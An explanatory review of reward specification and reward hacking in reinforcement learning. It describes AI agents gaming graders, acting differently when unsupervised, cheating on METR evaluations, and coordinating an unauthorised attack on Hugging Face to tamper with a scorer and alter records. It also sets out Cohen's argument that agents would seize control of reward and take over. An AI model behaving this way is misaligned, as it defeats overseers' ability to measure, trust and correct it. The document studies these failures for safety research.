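Skalse and Abate prove that, for any modal goal and any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks the policies correctly. They also prove that no single reward does so in every environment, unless the goal doesn't really depend on what is possible. For example, a designer who knows a building can list every door that locks behind the robot and penalise it for going through them, but that reward is useless in a building with different doors.

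Remembering the past doesn't solve this, because the robot's route doesn't show whether it could have returned. Adding a map to the state would solve it, but someone has to supply the map or the robot has to learn it. Skalse and Abate object that this is contrary to the spirit of reinforcement learning, which is supposed to work in unknown environments. Modal goals can still be useful. For example, a robot trained in a simulator might do better to avoid states close to an accident, not just the accident itself, since the simulator may underestimate the danger.

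### Rewards with several numbers

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) propose giving the agent a list of separate rewards, called a vector, instead of one number. They argue that a weighted sum of the rewards can miss good compromises. Suppose a taxi can drive in three ways, which score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for speed and comfort. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extremes scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so an agent that maximizes the weighted sum never chooses the compromise.

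This is an argument against fixed weights more than against scalar reward. Choosing between the extremes by coin toss averages 5 for speed and 5 for comfort, which beats the compromise if only averages matter. If every passenger needs some of both, the designer can set the reward for each trip to the lower of its two scores, so that the compromise earns 4 and each extreme earns 0.

A better argument for vectors is that they keep information that a single number loses. An agent that learns about travel time, energy use and harm separately can adapt quickly when priorities change and can refer unfamiliar trade-offs to a person. After an accident, investigators can see what trade-off the agent made. Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have many drives, such as hunger, thirst and the avoidance of pain, and no single signal that combines them. They acknowledge that an agent trained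 on one reward might develop separate internal signals, just as evolution produced animals with many drives, but they consider it more practical to design the signals directly.

A vector reward still needs a rule for choosing between its components. If that rule satisfies Bowling and colleagues' five axioms, a single reward can express the same goal. The designer therefore has to give up at least one axiom to use a vector for goals that a single reward cannot express.

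### Goods that resist comparison

Completeness excludes goals that contain incomparable values. *Three Dogmas* draws on the philosopher Ruth Chang's discussion of such values and gives happiness and justice as possible examples. It also asks what common unit could measure both a walk on the beach and a breakfast. Chang points out that a stick can't simply be greater than a billiard ball, only greater in some respect, such as length or mass. Memory doesn't solve this problem, because even a complete record of both experiences wouldn't show how to compare them.

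The partial rankings that Abel and colleagues studied in 2021 suggest a limited answer. A designer can list only the comparisons she is sure about and look for a reward that respects them all. If one exists, it expresses everything she has decided. But the reward also ranks every pair she left open, and an agent that maximises it will act on those rankings as firmly as on the rest. The designer might have preferred the agent to ask, or to leave the choice to someone else. *Three Dogmas* advises researchers to know what the axioms exclude and to consider other ways of describing goals, but it doesn't recommend abandoning reward because of this problem.

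### What win-or-lose rewards can express

A reward of 1 or 0 at the end of an episode can depend on the whole history. If the grader always gives the same reward to the same history, the designer has divided all histories into successes and failures, and the goal is to maximise the probability of success. The condition for success can be complicated, such as "exactly one pill", "at least four deliveries within the energy limit" or "every test passes and the program runs in under a second".

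A win-or-lose reward has only two grades, so it can't express a goal with three. For example, taking one pill might have a utility of 1, taking no pill 0.6 and taking a dangerous double dose 0. The table compares three policies under different rewards.

| Policy | Expected utility | Reward 1 only for one pill | Reward 1 for one pill or none | Randomised reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one pill | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
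| Never a pill | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| One pill or two, with equal chances | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only one pill counts as success, the reward ranks the dangerous gamble above giving nothing. If giving nothing also counts, the robot has no reason to give the pill. The last column solves the problem by making the reward for a day with no pill random. Such a day earns 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, while one pill always earns 1 and two pills always earn 0.

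The same method works for any utility function with a lowest value m and a highest value M. First, rescale it to run from 0 to 1:

v(h) = [u(h) − m] / (M − m)

At the end of history h, the grader pays 1 with probability v(h) and 0 otherwise. The expected reward for that history is v(h), so the expected return of a policy is

expected return = Σ P(h) v(h) = (expected utility − m) / (M − m)

Subtracting m and dividing by a positive number doesn't change the order of the policies, so a randomised binary reward can express any goal that maximises the expected value of a bounded utility over histories. One such goal is to maximise the expected square root of a trader's profit, if the profit has an upper limit and can't be negative. The construction mirrors von Neumann and Morgenstern's proof, which compares each history with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The history's utility is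 the probability of the best outcome that makes the gamble exactly as good as the history, and here the grader runs that gamble.

The reward must arrive once, at the end and without discounting, or the length of an episode would also affect its value. Such a reward still can't express goals that violate an expected-utility axiom, such as the limit on average energy use. The NP-hardness result for rewards of 0 and 1 doesn't apply, because it is about fixed rewards for states, not random rewards for whole histories.

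The randomised reward shows what two values can express, but it is rarely a sensible way to train an agent. A grader that knows v(h) could give that number as the reward, which would produce the same expected return with less noise. If two histories are worth 0.6 and 0.5, these direct rewards show which is better after one attempt at each. With random rewards, it takes about 200 attempts at each before the difference is twice its standard error.

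In both cases, the grader needs to know how good each history is.

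## What the designer's reward channel has to guarantee

A real grader often has little evidence of how good a history is. It may have only a test result, a sensor reading or a person's rating. The *reward channel* is the whole path from what happened in the world to the number used in training. The usual formulation of reinforcement learning takes five things about this channel for granted:

- The designer can recognise success.
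- The grader rarely makes mistakes.
- Training will not find the mistakes that remain.
- The number reaches the training algorithm unaltered.
- The agent's actions affect the number only through the outcome of the task.

Chess meets all these conditions almost perfectly. Many of the tasks that people now give to language models do not.

### Board games, software and honesty

The rules of chess define checkmate, so even a designer who plays badly can recognise a win. No such rule defines when a program has been repaired, especially if the designer also wants code that other programmers can understand. Honesty is even harder to recognise, because an honest answer is one that matches what the speaker believes. A grader with an answer key checks whether the answer is true, so it fails a model that sincerely repeats an error and passes one that says something it doesn't believe but that happens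 to be true.

A short program can apply the rules of chess without mistakes, but software tests can pass a faulty program or reject a correct one, for instance because it prints its result in an unexpected format. Training would expose any mistakes in a chess grader too. If the grader wrongly scored one unusual position as a win for White, a program that reached this position in self-play would learn to steer towards it.

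AlphaZero could move pieces on a simulated board, but no legal move could change the memory that held the score. A coding agent that can edit its tests may also be able to alter the log of its actions or the program that reads the results.

A chess move can affect the score only through its effect on the game, but a person grading an answer may also respond to its length or confident tone. A grader who asks a model whether it ran the tests, but can't see the log, gives "yes" the same rating whether or not it is true.

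### How a rare exploit takes over

Suppose a coding agent has two strategies. Honest work passes the checks in 30% of attempts, and every such pass is a real success. An exploit passes in 95% of attempts and achieves nothing. The agent starts by using the exploit in 1 attempt in 1,000. In a simple model of training, the weight of each strategy grows exponentially with its average reward, so after t units of training

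odds of the exploit against honest work = (1/999) × e^(0.95t) / e^(0.30t) = e^(0.65t) / 999

The two strategies are equally common when t = ln 999 / 0.65, or about 10.6.

| Units of training | Attempts that use the exploit | Attempts that pass | Real successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30.1% | 30.0% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| 10.6 | 50.0% | 62.5% | 15.0% |
| 15 | 94.5% | 91.4% | 1.7% |
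| 20 | 99.8% | 94.9% | 0.1% |

A designer who watches only the pass rate sees steady improvement. Making the exploit rarer at the start delays it only slightly. At 1 attempt in a million, it draws level after about 21 units. Lowering its pass rate instead helps more. At 40%, it would need about 69 units to draw level, and below 30% it would die out.

The speed also depends on the algorithm, though the direction is the same in every case. Under the average REINFORCE update for a policy with one parameter, the factor p(1 − p) slows learning while the exploit is rare, and the two strategies become equally likely only after about 1,560 units. GRPO's division by the standard deviation roughly halves that number.

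*Rate or Fate?* (2026), an analysis of GRPO with unreliable graders, gives a general condition based on the share of right answers that the grader accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Training makes wrong answers rarer if this difference is positive and makes them come to dominate if it is negative. If honest work counts as the right answer and the exploit as the wrong one, the difference is 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.65, so the exploit would come to dominate.

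Measuring the same grader on individual programs gives a misleadingly good result. At the start, the checks accept every correct program and only about 0.14% of incorrect ones, so the difference between the two acceptance rates is almost 1. Even when the exploit accounts for half of all attempts, the difference is still +0.44. The exploit spreads anyway because the agent can choose to work honestly but cannot guarantee a correct program, and honest work produces one only 30% of the time. A designer who tests the grader on a sample of ordinary attempts could therefore find it nearly perfect and still end up with an agent that cheats.

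The exploit's advantage also depends on how hard the task is. Training would favour honest work if it succeeded more than 95% of the time. If the task were impossible, any exploit that ever passed would do better.

Accidental mistakes in a grader can be harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), a preregistered experiment, trained three families of models on test suites that wrongly accept some programs but still separate right from wrong on average. As the theory predicts, training did not make the wrongly accepted programs more common. Their share drifted down in one family and stayed flat in the other two. However, nearly half of the reward that the suites gave by mistake went to programs with real bugs, mostly on a predictable group of tasks. These suites had ordinary gaps, so the result may not hold for a suite that one strategy can pass almost every time.

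### When observed reward differs from true reward

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe all such failures with one model. Each state s has a true reward between 0 and 1, which the agent never sees. A *corruption function* C, which can differ from state to state, turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

observed reward(s) = C_s(true reward(s))

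In an uncorrupted state, the corruption function C leaves the true reward unchanged. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading, so in that state C turns every true reward into 1. The model also covers the boat in CoastRunners, whose sensors worked but whose reward did not match the goal of winning the race, and an agent that takes control of its own reward signal.

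Their first theorem is that no agent can reliably do well when there are no limits on how the reward can be corrupted. Suppose the robot observes a reward of 0.8 for baking in the kitchen and 1 for standing in the shower. Two different worlds could produce these readings.

| | Kitchen | Shower |
|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.8 | 1 |
| True reward if the shower reading is wrong | 0.8 | 0 |
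| True reward if the kitchen reading is wrong | 0.2 | 1 |

In each room, the two possible true rewards add up to 1. The robot observes the same numbers in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both, and over 100 steps its true rewards in the two worlds must total 100. The best possible totals are 80 in one world and 100 in the other, or 180 together. The robot therefore falls 80 short across the two worlds, and at least 40 short in one of them. The worst possible robot would fall 80 short in one world.

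The missed reward is called *regret*. Under the theorem, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues do not find this surprising, because unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between observed and true reward.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" then considers a much easier problem, in which the agent can reach every state and stay there, most states give a reasonable reward, and at most two states are corrupt. It constructs a set of such worlds in which an agent that maximises observed reward can still end up in the worst state forever. With 100 states that might be corrupt, the agent misses 0.99 of a possible 1 in true reward per step. An agent that uses observed reward only as evidence about true reward can do just as badly, because it cannot tell which observed rewards are wrong.

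### Independent evidence about reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns about the reward in a state only by being there. If the robot's sensor is faulty in the shower, the robot has no other source of information about the reward there. Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen whether standing in the shower has any value.

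Suppose rewards are 0 or 1, the robot observes 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, and at most one room corrupts its readings. The robot can rule out only a true reward of 1 in the kitchen and 0 in the shower, since both readings would then be wrong. If it can ask about the rewards in both rooms while in each room, and gets the same answers both times, the answers must be right, because a false answer given in both rooms would mean that both were corrupt.

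The general theorem gives two ways to establish the true reward of a state. The agent can observe the state's reward from a state that the designer knows is safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q are corrupt, so that a majority must be right. For example, if at most two states are corrupt, five observing states are enough. When every state meets one of these conditions, the agent can learn the true reward in finite expected time, and its average regret falls to zero.

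For a coding agent, a safe state might be a separate machine that reruns the finished program with tests the agent has never been able to touch. This protects against altered files and logs, but not against a fault in the tests themselves, because the theorem assumes that errors depend on where the agent observes the reward, not on what it is observing. Graders with the same blind spot will all make the same mistake, and a person who believes a false answer will approve it wherever they review it.

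If independent evidence is unavailable, Everitt and colleagues suggest optimising less aggressively. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among the states with high observed reward, rather than always choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt and good states are plentiful, it misses no more than about 6% of the possible reward.

Quantilising helps least on tasks where honest success is rare, as the exploit example shows. Before training, about 30% of the agent's attempts are honest and pass, while fewer than 0.1% are exploits that pass, so a passing attempt picked at random is an exploit only 0.3% of the time. If honest work succeeded only once in 10,000 attempts, about 90% of passing attempts would be exploits.

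### Hackable proxies

A designer might hope to avoid all this by finding an imperfect reward that is still safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what that would require. They call the reward used in training a *proxy*, and they call it *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

proxy return of π < proxy return of π′, but true return of π > true return of π′

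In other words, some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot always cleans the same rooms. The robot might neglect the kitchen, but the kitchen is worth too little to reverse any comparison the proxy makes.

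Random choices remove this protection. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, so its proxy and true returns are both 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the bedroom too. Its proxy return is 0.5 and its true return is 1.5, so the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite orders.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when an agent may choose its actions at random, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or treats them all as equal. This is true even if we consider only policies that do well on the proxy. Finite sets of policies allow other exceptions, such as the proxy that leaves out the kitchen.

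Some inaccurate graders still rank policies correctly. If a grader accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, whatever the agent did to produce them, the expected reward is 0.1 + 0.8 × P(success). This rises with the probability of success, so the errors add noise without changing the ranking. The ranking can be wrong when the chance of acceptance depends on something other than success, such as whether the agent used an exploit.

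The test for hackability is very strict. A grader fails if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if the difference is tiny and training never comes near either policy. Nearly every real grader would fail. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and suggest that future work look for proxies that are approximately safe or safe under limited optimisation.

### Why optimising a proxy can help and then harm

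*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. The harm can come late. Suppose an agent has 12 hours to write a report, and a researched finding takes two hours while an unsupported claim takes one. The designer wants researched findings, but the grader counts both.

Starting from a blank page, the agent adds researched findings and unsupported claims at the same rate. After 12 hours it has four of each, for a proxy score of 8 and a true score of 4. It can now raise the proxy score only by replacing a researched finding with two unsupported claims. If it keeps doing so, it ends with 12 unsupported claims, a proxy score of 12 and a true score of 0.

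Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, show that the same geometry applies to policies. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are its discounted action frequencies, which Abel and colleagues also used to find a reward for a task. Each reward function defines the direction in which expected return rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. In the report example, the 12-hour limit is one of these faces.

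If the angle between the proxy and true directions is less than 90°, moving straight along the proxy direction also raises the true return. Once the policy reaches a face, it has to turn and follow the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true return. The policy can meet many faces, and each turn carries this risk. A smaller angle between the two rewards makes a harmful turn less likely.

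Each turn also slows the gain in the proxy per unit of distance, which gives the designer a warning. If the angle is at most θ, Karwowski and colleagues prove that training should stop when this gain falls below

sin θ × length of the proxy's reward vector

Past that point, further training would lower at least one of the rewards that could be the true one. In the report example, the proxy direction is (1, 1), with length √2, and the true direction is (1, 0), so the angle is 45° and the threshold is 1. The gain is 1.41 while the agent adds both kinds of finding, but drops to 0.45 once it starts replacing one with the other, so the rule stops it at four of each. Stopping there is safe but not ideal, since six researched findings would have fitted into 12 hours.

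Karwowski and colleagues tested the theory in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy increased. Early stopping prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The 19.3% is not an estimate for real systems, since designers do not choose their proxies at random. Early stopping also needs a reliable limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and its guarantee no longer holds if the actual angle is larger.

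### Grader failures in language-model agents

An experimenter needs a second score, which the agent does not receive, to measure how far a grader's score departs from the designer's aim. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) uses small grid puzzles with both scores. The *observed* reward is used in training, and the *hidden* reward measures what the designer wanted. In one puzzle, a shortcut crosses a forbidden square, but the observed reward includes the penalty for crossing it only when a supervisor is present. In another, the designer wants a boat to complete laps of a track, but the boat earns reward for crossing arrows.

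On the shortcut puzzle, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini averaged an observed reward of 28.1 and a hidden reward of 13.4 before any training on the puzzles. The prompts did not tell the models what the puzzles were for, so some of the gap could reflect confusion about the task. Çağatan and Zhao checked this by telling one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps. Its hidden reward on the boat puzzle rose from −9 to 22, still far short of the 48 that a related reasoning model achieved without being told.

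A model could also earn high hidden reward without understanding the aim. One puzzle tests whether an agent avoids a square that may shut it down. The same reasoning model scored very well because it mistook the square for an item to collect and walked into it.

Çağatan and Zhao then trained four smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, using GRPO. These models started with low scores and no comparable gap between the two rewards. On the shortcut puzzle, the 14-billion-parameter model reached an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden reward of about 25. On the boat puzzle, the two largest models learned to move back and forth over one arrow, which earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0. Finer credit assignment, prompts that encouraged exploration and a longer memory of past moves all failed to fix the shortcut problem. A bonus for more random choices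 had no useful effect on either puzzle.

The two failures have different causes. On the shortcut puzzle, the forbidden route earns more reward when nobody is watching, so fixing this failure requires a better reward. On the boat puzzle, completing laps would have earned an observed reward of about 50, more than twice what the models earned by moving back and forth. They settled on the worse strategy because they never tried a full lap, so better exploration could in principle fix this failure.

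Cheating can also make a capable model's abilities hard to measure. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test uses more than 100 coding tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher rate of detected cheating than any other public model it had tested with the same software. METR counted an attempt as cheating if it exploited a bug in the test or used a forbidden strategy, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer.

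| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although the model's behaviour is the same in every row. A model that cheats successfully might also have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the cheat as a failure may underestimate the model's ability. METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. It also notes that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

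In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents shared information through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The most common reason they gave in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick or tamper with it.

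Some of the test problems were impossible to solve honestly, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The agents quickly found a general way to cheat, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would reject an obvious cheat, so they spent much of their effort making cheats look legitimate and studying the scorer. Evidently, agents that expect a scorer to catch them cheating can make it a target.

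The agents also undermined the assumption that each attempt is independent. Some deliberately ended their own attempts in order to gather information for the others, even though a score for a single attempt would not reward this. Other agents tried to alter the records of what they had done, though the investigators did not see them change the original source of the transcripts.

The finding about motives rests on what the agents wrote, and some agents gave other reasons, such as looking for solutions to particular tasks. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the transcripts. They did not notice it lying in its analysis, but Mother Jones reports that they were not confident they would have detected a lie.

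## The view that reward is only evidence about the goal

A designer can respond to attacks like the one on Hugging Face by guarding the scorer more closely, but some researchers propose changing the agent's objective instead. On their view, an agent should treat reward as evidence about what its designer wants, and pursue what the designer wants rather than the reward itself. Similarly, someone who wants a warm room doesn't hold a match under the thermometer, because the reading matters only as evidence about the room's temperature.

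The motivation for this view is an argument that any agent planning to maximise the reward it receives has a reason to take control of the reward channel.

### The delusion box

Daniel Dewey argued in *Learning What to Value* (2011) that reinforcement learning in the real world can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which is not a human goal. A person might send reward whenever a patient recovers, but the agent's objective is defined only in terms of the reward.

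In the same year, Ring and Orseau's *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* described what such an agent would do if it could control its own inputs. Everything the agent observes, including its reward, first passes through a *delusion box*, which runs a program the agent writes. An agent that maximises reward can make the box output the highest possible reward, 1, at every step.

The agent may not be sure that the box exists. Let P be the probability that it does, and r̄ the average reward the agent would get without using it. Using the box earns at least P × 1 per step on average. Ignoring it earns at most P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1, if we generously assume perfect reward in a world with no box. The first amount is larger when

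P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that averages 0.6 honestly will therefore use the box once it is about 71% sure that the box exists, if not sooner.

Replacing reward with a goal doesn't help if the agent's observations determine whether it has reached the goal. Ring and Orseau argue that such an agent would program the box to show it the right observations whenever this was quicker than doing the task. An agent that aims to predict its observations would use the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge would avoid using the box constantly, because the box hides the world the agent wants to learn about.

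An agent that already gets perfect reward from the box can still have its code overwritten. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can do this, and conclude that the best reward-maximising agent would behave exactly like one whose only aim was to survive. Their agents are idealisations that no computer could run, and they describe their results more as statements with supporting arguments than as theorems.

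### Two explanations of the same reward

Ring and Orseau's agent has already learned about the box, whereas Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, ask what an agent would conclude if it had to work out for itself where reward comes from. They argue that the agent can never rule out that the designer's goal was simply to send the reward.

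Their thought experiment, which Michael Cohen explains in Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, removes the usual difficulty of measuring success. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the number, software reads it, and the agent receives the result as reward. Two models fit everything the agent has seen so far: the *distal* model, in which reward equals the number on the box, and the *proximal* model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. The agent can find out which is right by holding paper showing a different number in front of the camera. The reward will match the number on the paper, so the agent will discard the distal model and start to maximise the number the camera sees.

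The designer could try to teach the agent otherwise by covering the camera herself and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. That model fits the new data just as well.

A small example shows when the test is worth running. An agent plays a series of games and wins 60% of them by fair play. In the past, every fair win has produced a recorded win and a reward of 1. The agent gives a probability of 0.9 to "reward follows a fair win" and 0.1 to "reward follows the recorded score". It could alter the record of one game to see what happens. The test game earns 0.1 on average, because altering the record brings reward only under the second explanation. If the test works, the agent alters every later record and earns 1 per game. If it fails,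 the agent returns to fair play. Over N games,

always playing fair = 0.6N

testing once = 0.1 + (N − 1) × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.64N − 0.54

Testing is better when 0.04N > 0.54, which means when at least 14 games remain. Over 100 games, testing earns 63.46 on average instead of 60. If the training process does read the record, the test is certain to succeed, although the agent gave it only a 10% chance.

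The number of games depends heavily on the prior probability and on how well the agent plays.

| Prior for "reward follows the record" | Games won by fair play | Games that must remain for the test to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | more than 13.5 |
| 10% | 95% | more than 171 |
| 1% | 60% | more than 148.5 |
| 1 in a million | 60% | more than about 1.5 million |

Discounting can also remove the incentive. In the original example, the test is worthwhile over an endless series of games only if the discount factor per game is above about 0.926. The threat of being shut down is a stronger deterrent. If the test had a 6.25% chance of ending all future play, it would not be worthwhile however many games remained.

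### Six assumptions

Cohen's argument depends on six assumptions about a very advanced agent. He also describes cases in which each would fail.

| Assumption | A case in which it would fail |
|---|---|
| 1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of reward at least as well as people do. | The task is so narrow that a fixed policy can do it without such reasoning. |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information. | The agent plans for the worst plausible outcome and lets a human mentor act when every option looks bad. |
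| 3. It does not consider the distal model far more likely than the proximal one from the start. | The agent only plays chess, so "I get reward for winning" is much simpler than a theory about computers on Earth. |
| 4. Testing the two models costs little. | Only the next few rewards count. |
| 5. Some available course of action would give the agent control of its reward. | The agent can only show text to an operator sealed in a room with it, and its episode ends before the door opens. |
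| 6. It can outwit the people who would stop it. | The agent is not much more capable than people are. |

One objection to the first two assumptions, discussed in the next section, is that trained policies do not normally plan for reward at all. Cohen replies that an agent facing unfamiliar tasks has to work out what earns reward as it goes. For instance, an agent that plays one new video game after another must look for signs of success in each. He also doubts that a system could maximise reward far better than any person without trying to.

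Even for an agent that plans for reward, the third assumption is doubtful, because nobody knows how to calculate which explanation a large neural network would favour. Cohen's best argument is that an agent that already has a detailed model of cameras and computers needs to add little to represent the proximal model. But two explanations can fit past data equally well without being equally likely. In the example, with a prior of one in a million, the test is worthwhile only if at least about 1.5 million games remain.

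The fourth assumption fails if even a small experiment is likely to get the agent shut down. Cohen accepts this for agents that could not defeat human opposition. He told Hear This Idea that any noticeable tampering short of taking over the world would get such an agent switched off, so tampering would be a poor way to earn long-term reward. The same reasoning gives a more powerful agent a reason to take over the world. Even once its reward was almost certain, it could use more energy and materials to make the reward slightly more secure, for example by building a defence against comets. Cohen does not expect other AI systems to prevent this, because an AI guard that maximised its own reward would accept an offer of guaranteed reward.

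Writing in The Decoder, the researchers concluded that deploying a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learning agent would probably be incompatible with human survival. That conclusion requires all six assumptions to hold, so it is a much less secure prediction about any particular system than the claim that reward maximisers have a reason to tamper. Ordinary tampering does not require the fifth and sixth assumptions. For example, a coding agent needs only write access to a log to alter its record.

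### Learning the goal from the reward

Now suppose that the game-playing agent tries to satisfy its designer instead of maximising reward. It assigns a probability of 0.9 to the designer wanting fair wins and 0.1 to the designer wanting high recorded scores. Fair play satisfies the designer in 60% of games under either hypothesis. Altering the record satisfies the designer only under the second, so its expected value is 0.1 per game, compared with 0.6 for fair play. Altering the record as a test would not help the agent learn which hypothesis is true, because the record would show a win under both. Fair play is therefore best for any number of games.

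Dewey proposed an agent of this kind, called a *value learner*. As LessWrong's *value learning* describes it, the agent considers every possible utility function and weights each by its probability. For each plan, it computes

value of plan = Σ P(h) Σ P(U | h) U(h)

The first sum covers the histories h that the plan might produce. The second covers the utility functions U, weighted by how likely each is to be the right one given everything in that history. A value learner can therefore plan to find out what people want. *Value learners & wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can deliver a sandwich to a customer's home or workplace. If the two are equally likely to be correct and a correct delivery has a utility of 1, guessing has an expected utility of 0.5, while asking first has 0.9 if the question reduces utility by 0.1.

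However, the agent's actions can also affect the evidence. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* warns that if an agent maximises its reward function while still learning it from a person's feedback, it can optimise the feedback too, manipulating the person to change what it learns.

Suppose a household robot thinks it equally likely that its owner wants dinner cooked or a room tidied. It can always tidy, but it cooks successfully only half the time. If it asks a neutral question and follows the answer, its expected value is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. It could also ask a leading question that always gets the answer "tidy". If its formula for P(U | h) assumes that the answer is true, this plan has an expected value of 1, so the robot asks the leading question. If the formula instead leaves the two tasks equally likely, because a leading question reveals nothing, tidying has an expected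 value of only 0.5, and the robot prefers the neutral question.

Treating reward as evidence therefore removes the incentive to tamper only if the agent correctly discounts evidence it has itself distorted.

### Inverse reward design

A reward function that a designer writes in advance is also evidence about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) developed this idea in *Inverse Reward Design*. A designer usually checks a reward by looking at the behaviour it produces in a few environments, so the agent should conclude only that the reward works well in those.

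The method has three steps:

1. Start with a prior over the reward functions that the designer might really intend.
2. For each intended reward, calculate how likely the designer would have been to write the reward the agent received. This probability is proportional to e^(β × intended return), where the intended return is how well the behaviour produced by the written reward would do in the design environment, judged by the intended reward. A larger β means a more careful designer.
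3. Use Bayes' rule to update the prior, then plan cautiously for the remaining possibilities.

In the boat race, suppose the agent considers it equally likely that the designer wants the boat to finish the course or to hit targets. She can write a reward for either, and writes one for hitting targets. The track on which she tested it had a loop, so a boat rewarded for targets never finished, and a boat rewarded for finishing hit too few targets to matter. If β = 3 and the return is 1 for the right behaviour and 0 for the wrong one, a designer who wanted targets would write this reward with probability e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%, and one who wanted a finish would write it with probability 5%. The agent can therefore be 95% sure that she wants targets.

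If the test track had no loop, both rewards would have produced the same behaviour. Either designer would then have written the target reward half the time, so the boat could not infer from that reward which designer wrote it. When the boat later reaches a track with a loop, it should still assign the two goals equal probability.

In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' main example, a robot encounters lava, but its designer had thought only about grass, dirt and the target. Suppose reaching the target adds 20 to the score and each step subtracts 1. A direct route takes 4 steps across the lava, and a detour takes 10. The written reward has no penalty for lava, so the direct route scores 16 and the detour 10. The robot assigns a 10% probability to the designer considering a lava crossing a loss of 100. The direct route then scores 0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × (−84) = 6 on average, which is less than 10, so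 the robot takes the detour. In the researchers' small simulations, robots that planned this way avoided lava much more reliably than robots that followed the written reward.

Their robot was even more cautious, because it chose the route with the best worst case among the rewards it considered plausible. If the penalty for crossing might be only 10, the direct route would be worth 15 on average, but its worst case would be 6, so the robot would still take the detour. A robot that plans this way could end up doing very little in a world full of unfamiliar things.

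### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's goal from their behaviour. The usual version assumes that the person acts as if nobody were watching. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead treat the person and the robot as partners in a game. Both try to maximise the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot learns about the reward by watching the person, and the person can choose actions that teach the robot.

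In one of the paper's examples, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples.

| The person makes | Value of the person's work | The robot then makes | Value of the robot's work | Total |
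|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

Someone working alone would make two staples. Here it is better to make one of each, giving up 0.02 to show the robot that the preference is weak. The robot also has to understand why the person chose this, because it would misread the choice if it assumed the person was doing what would be best when working alone.

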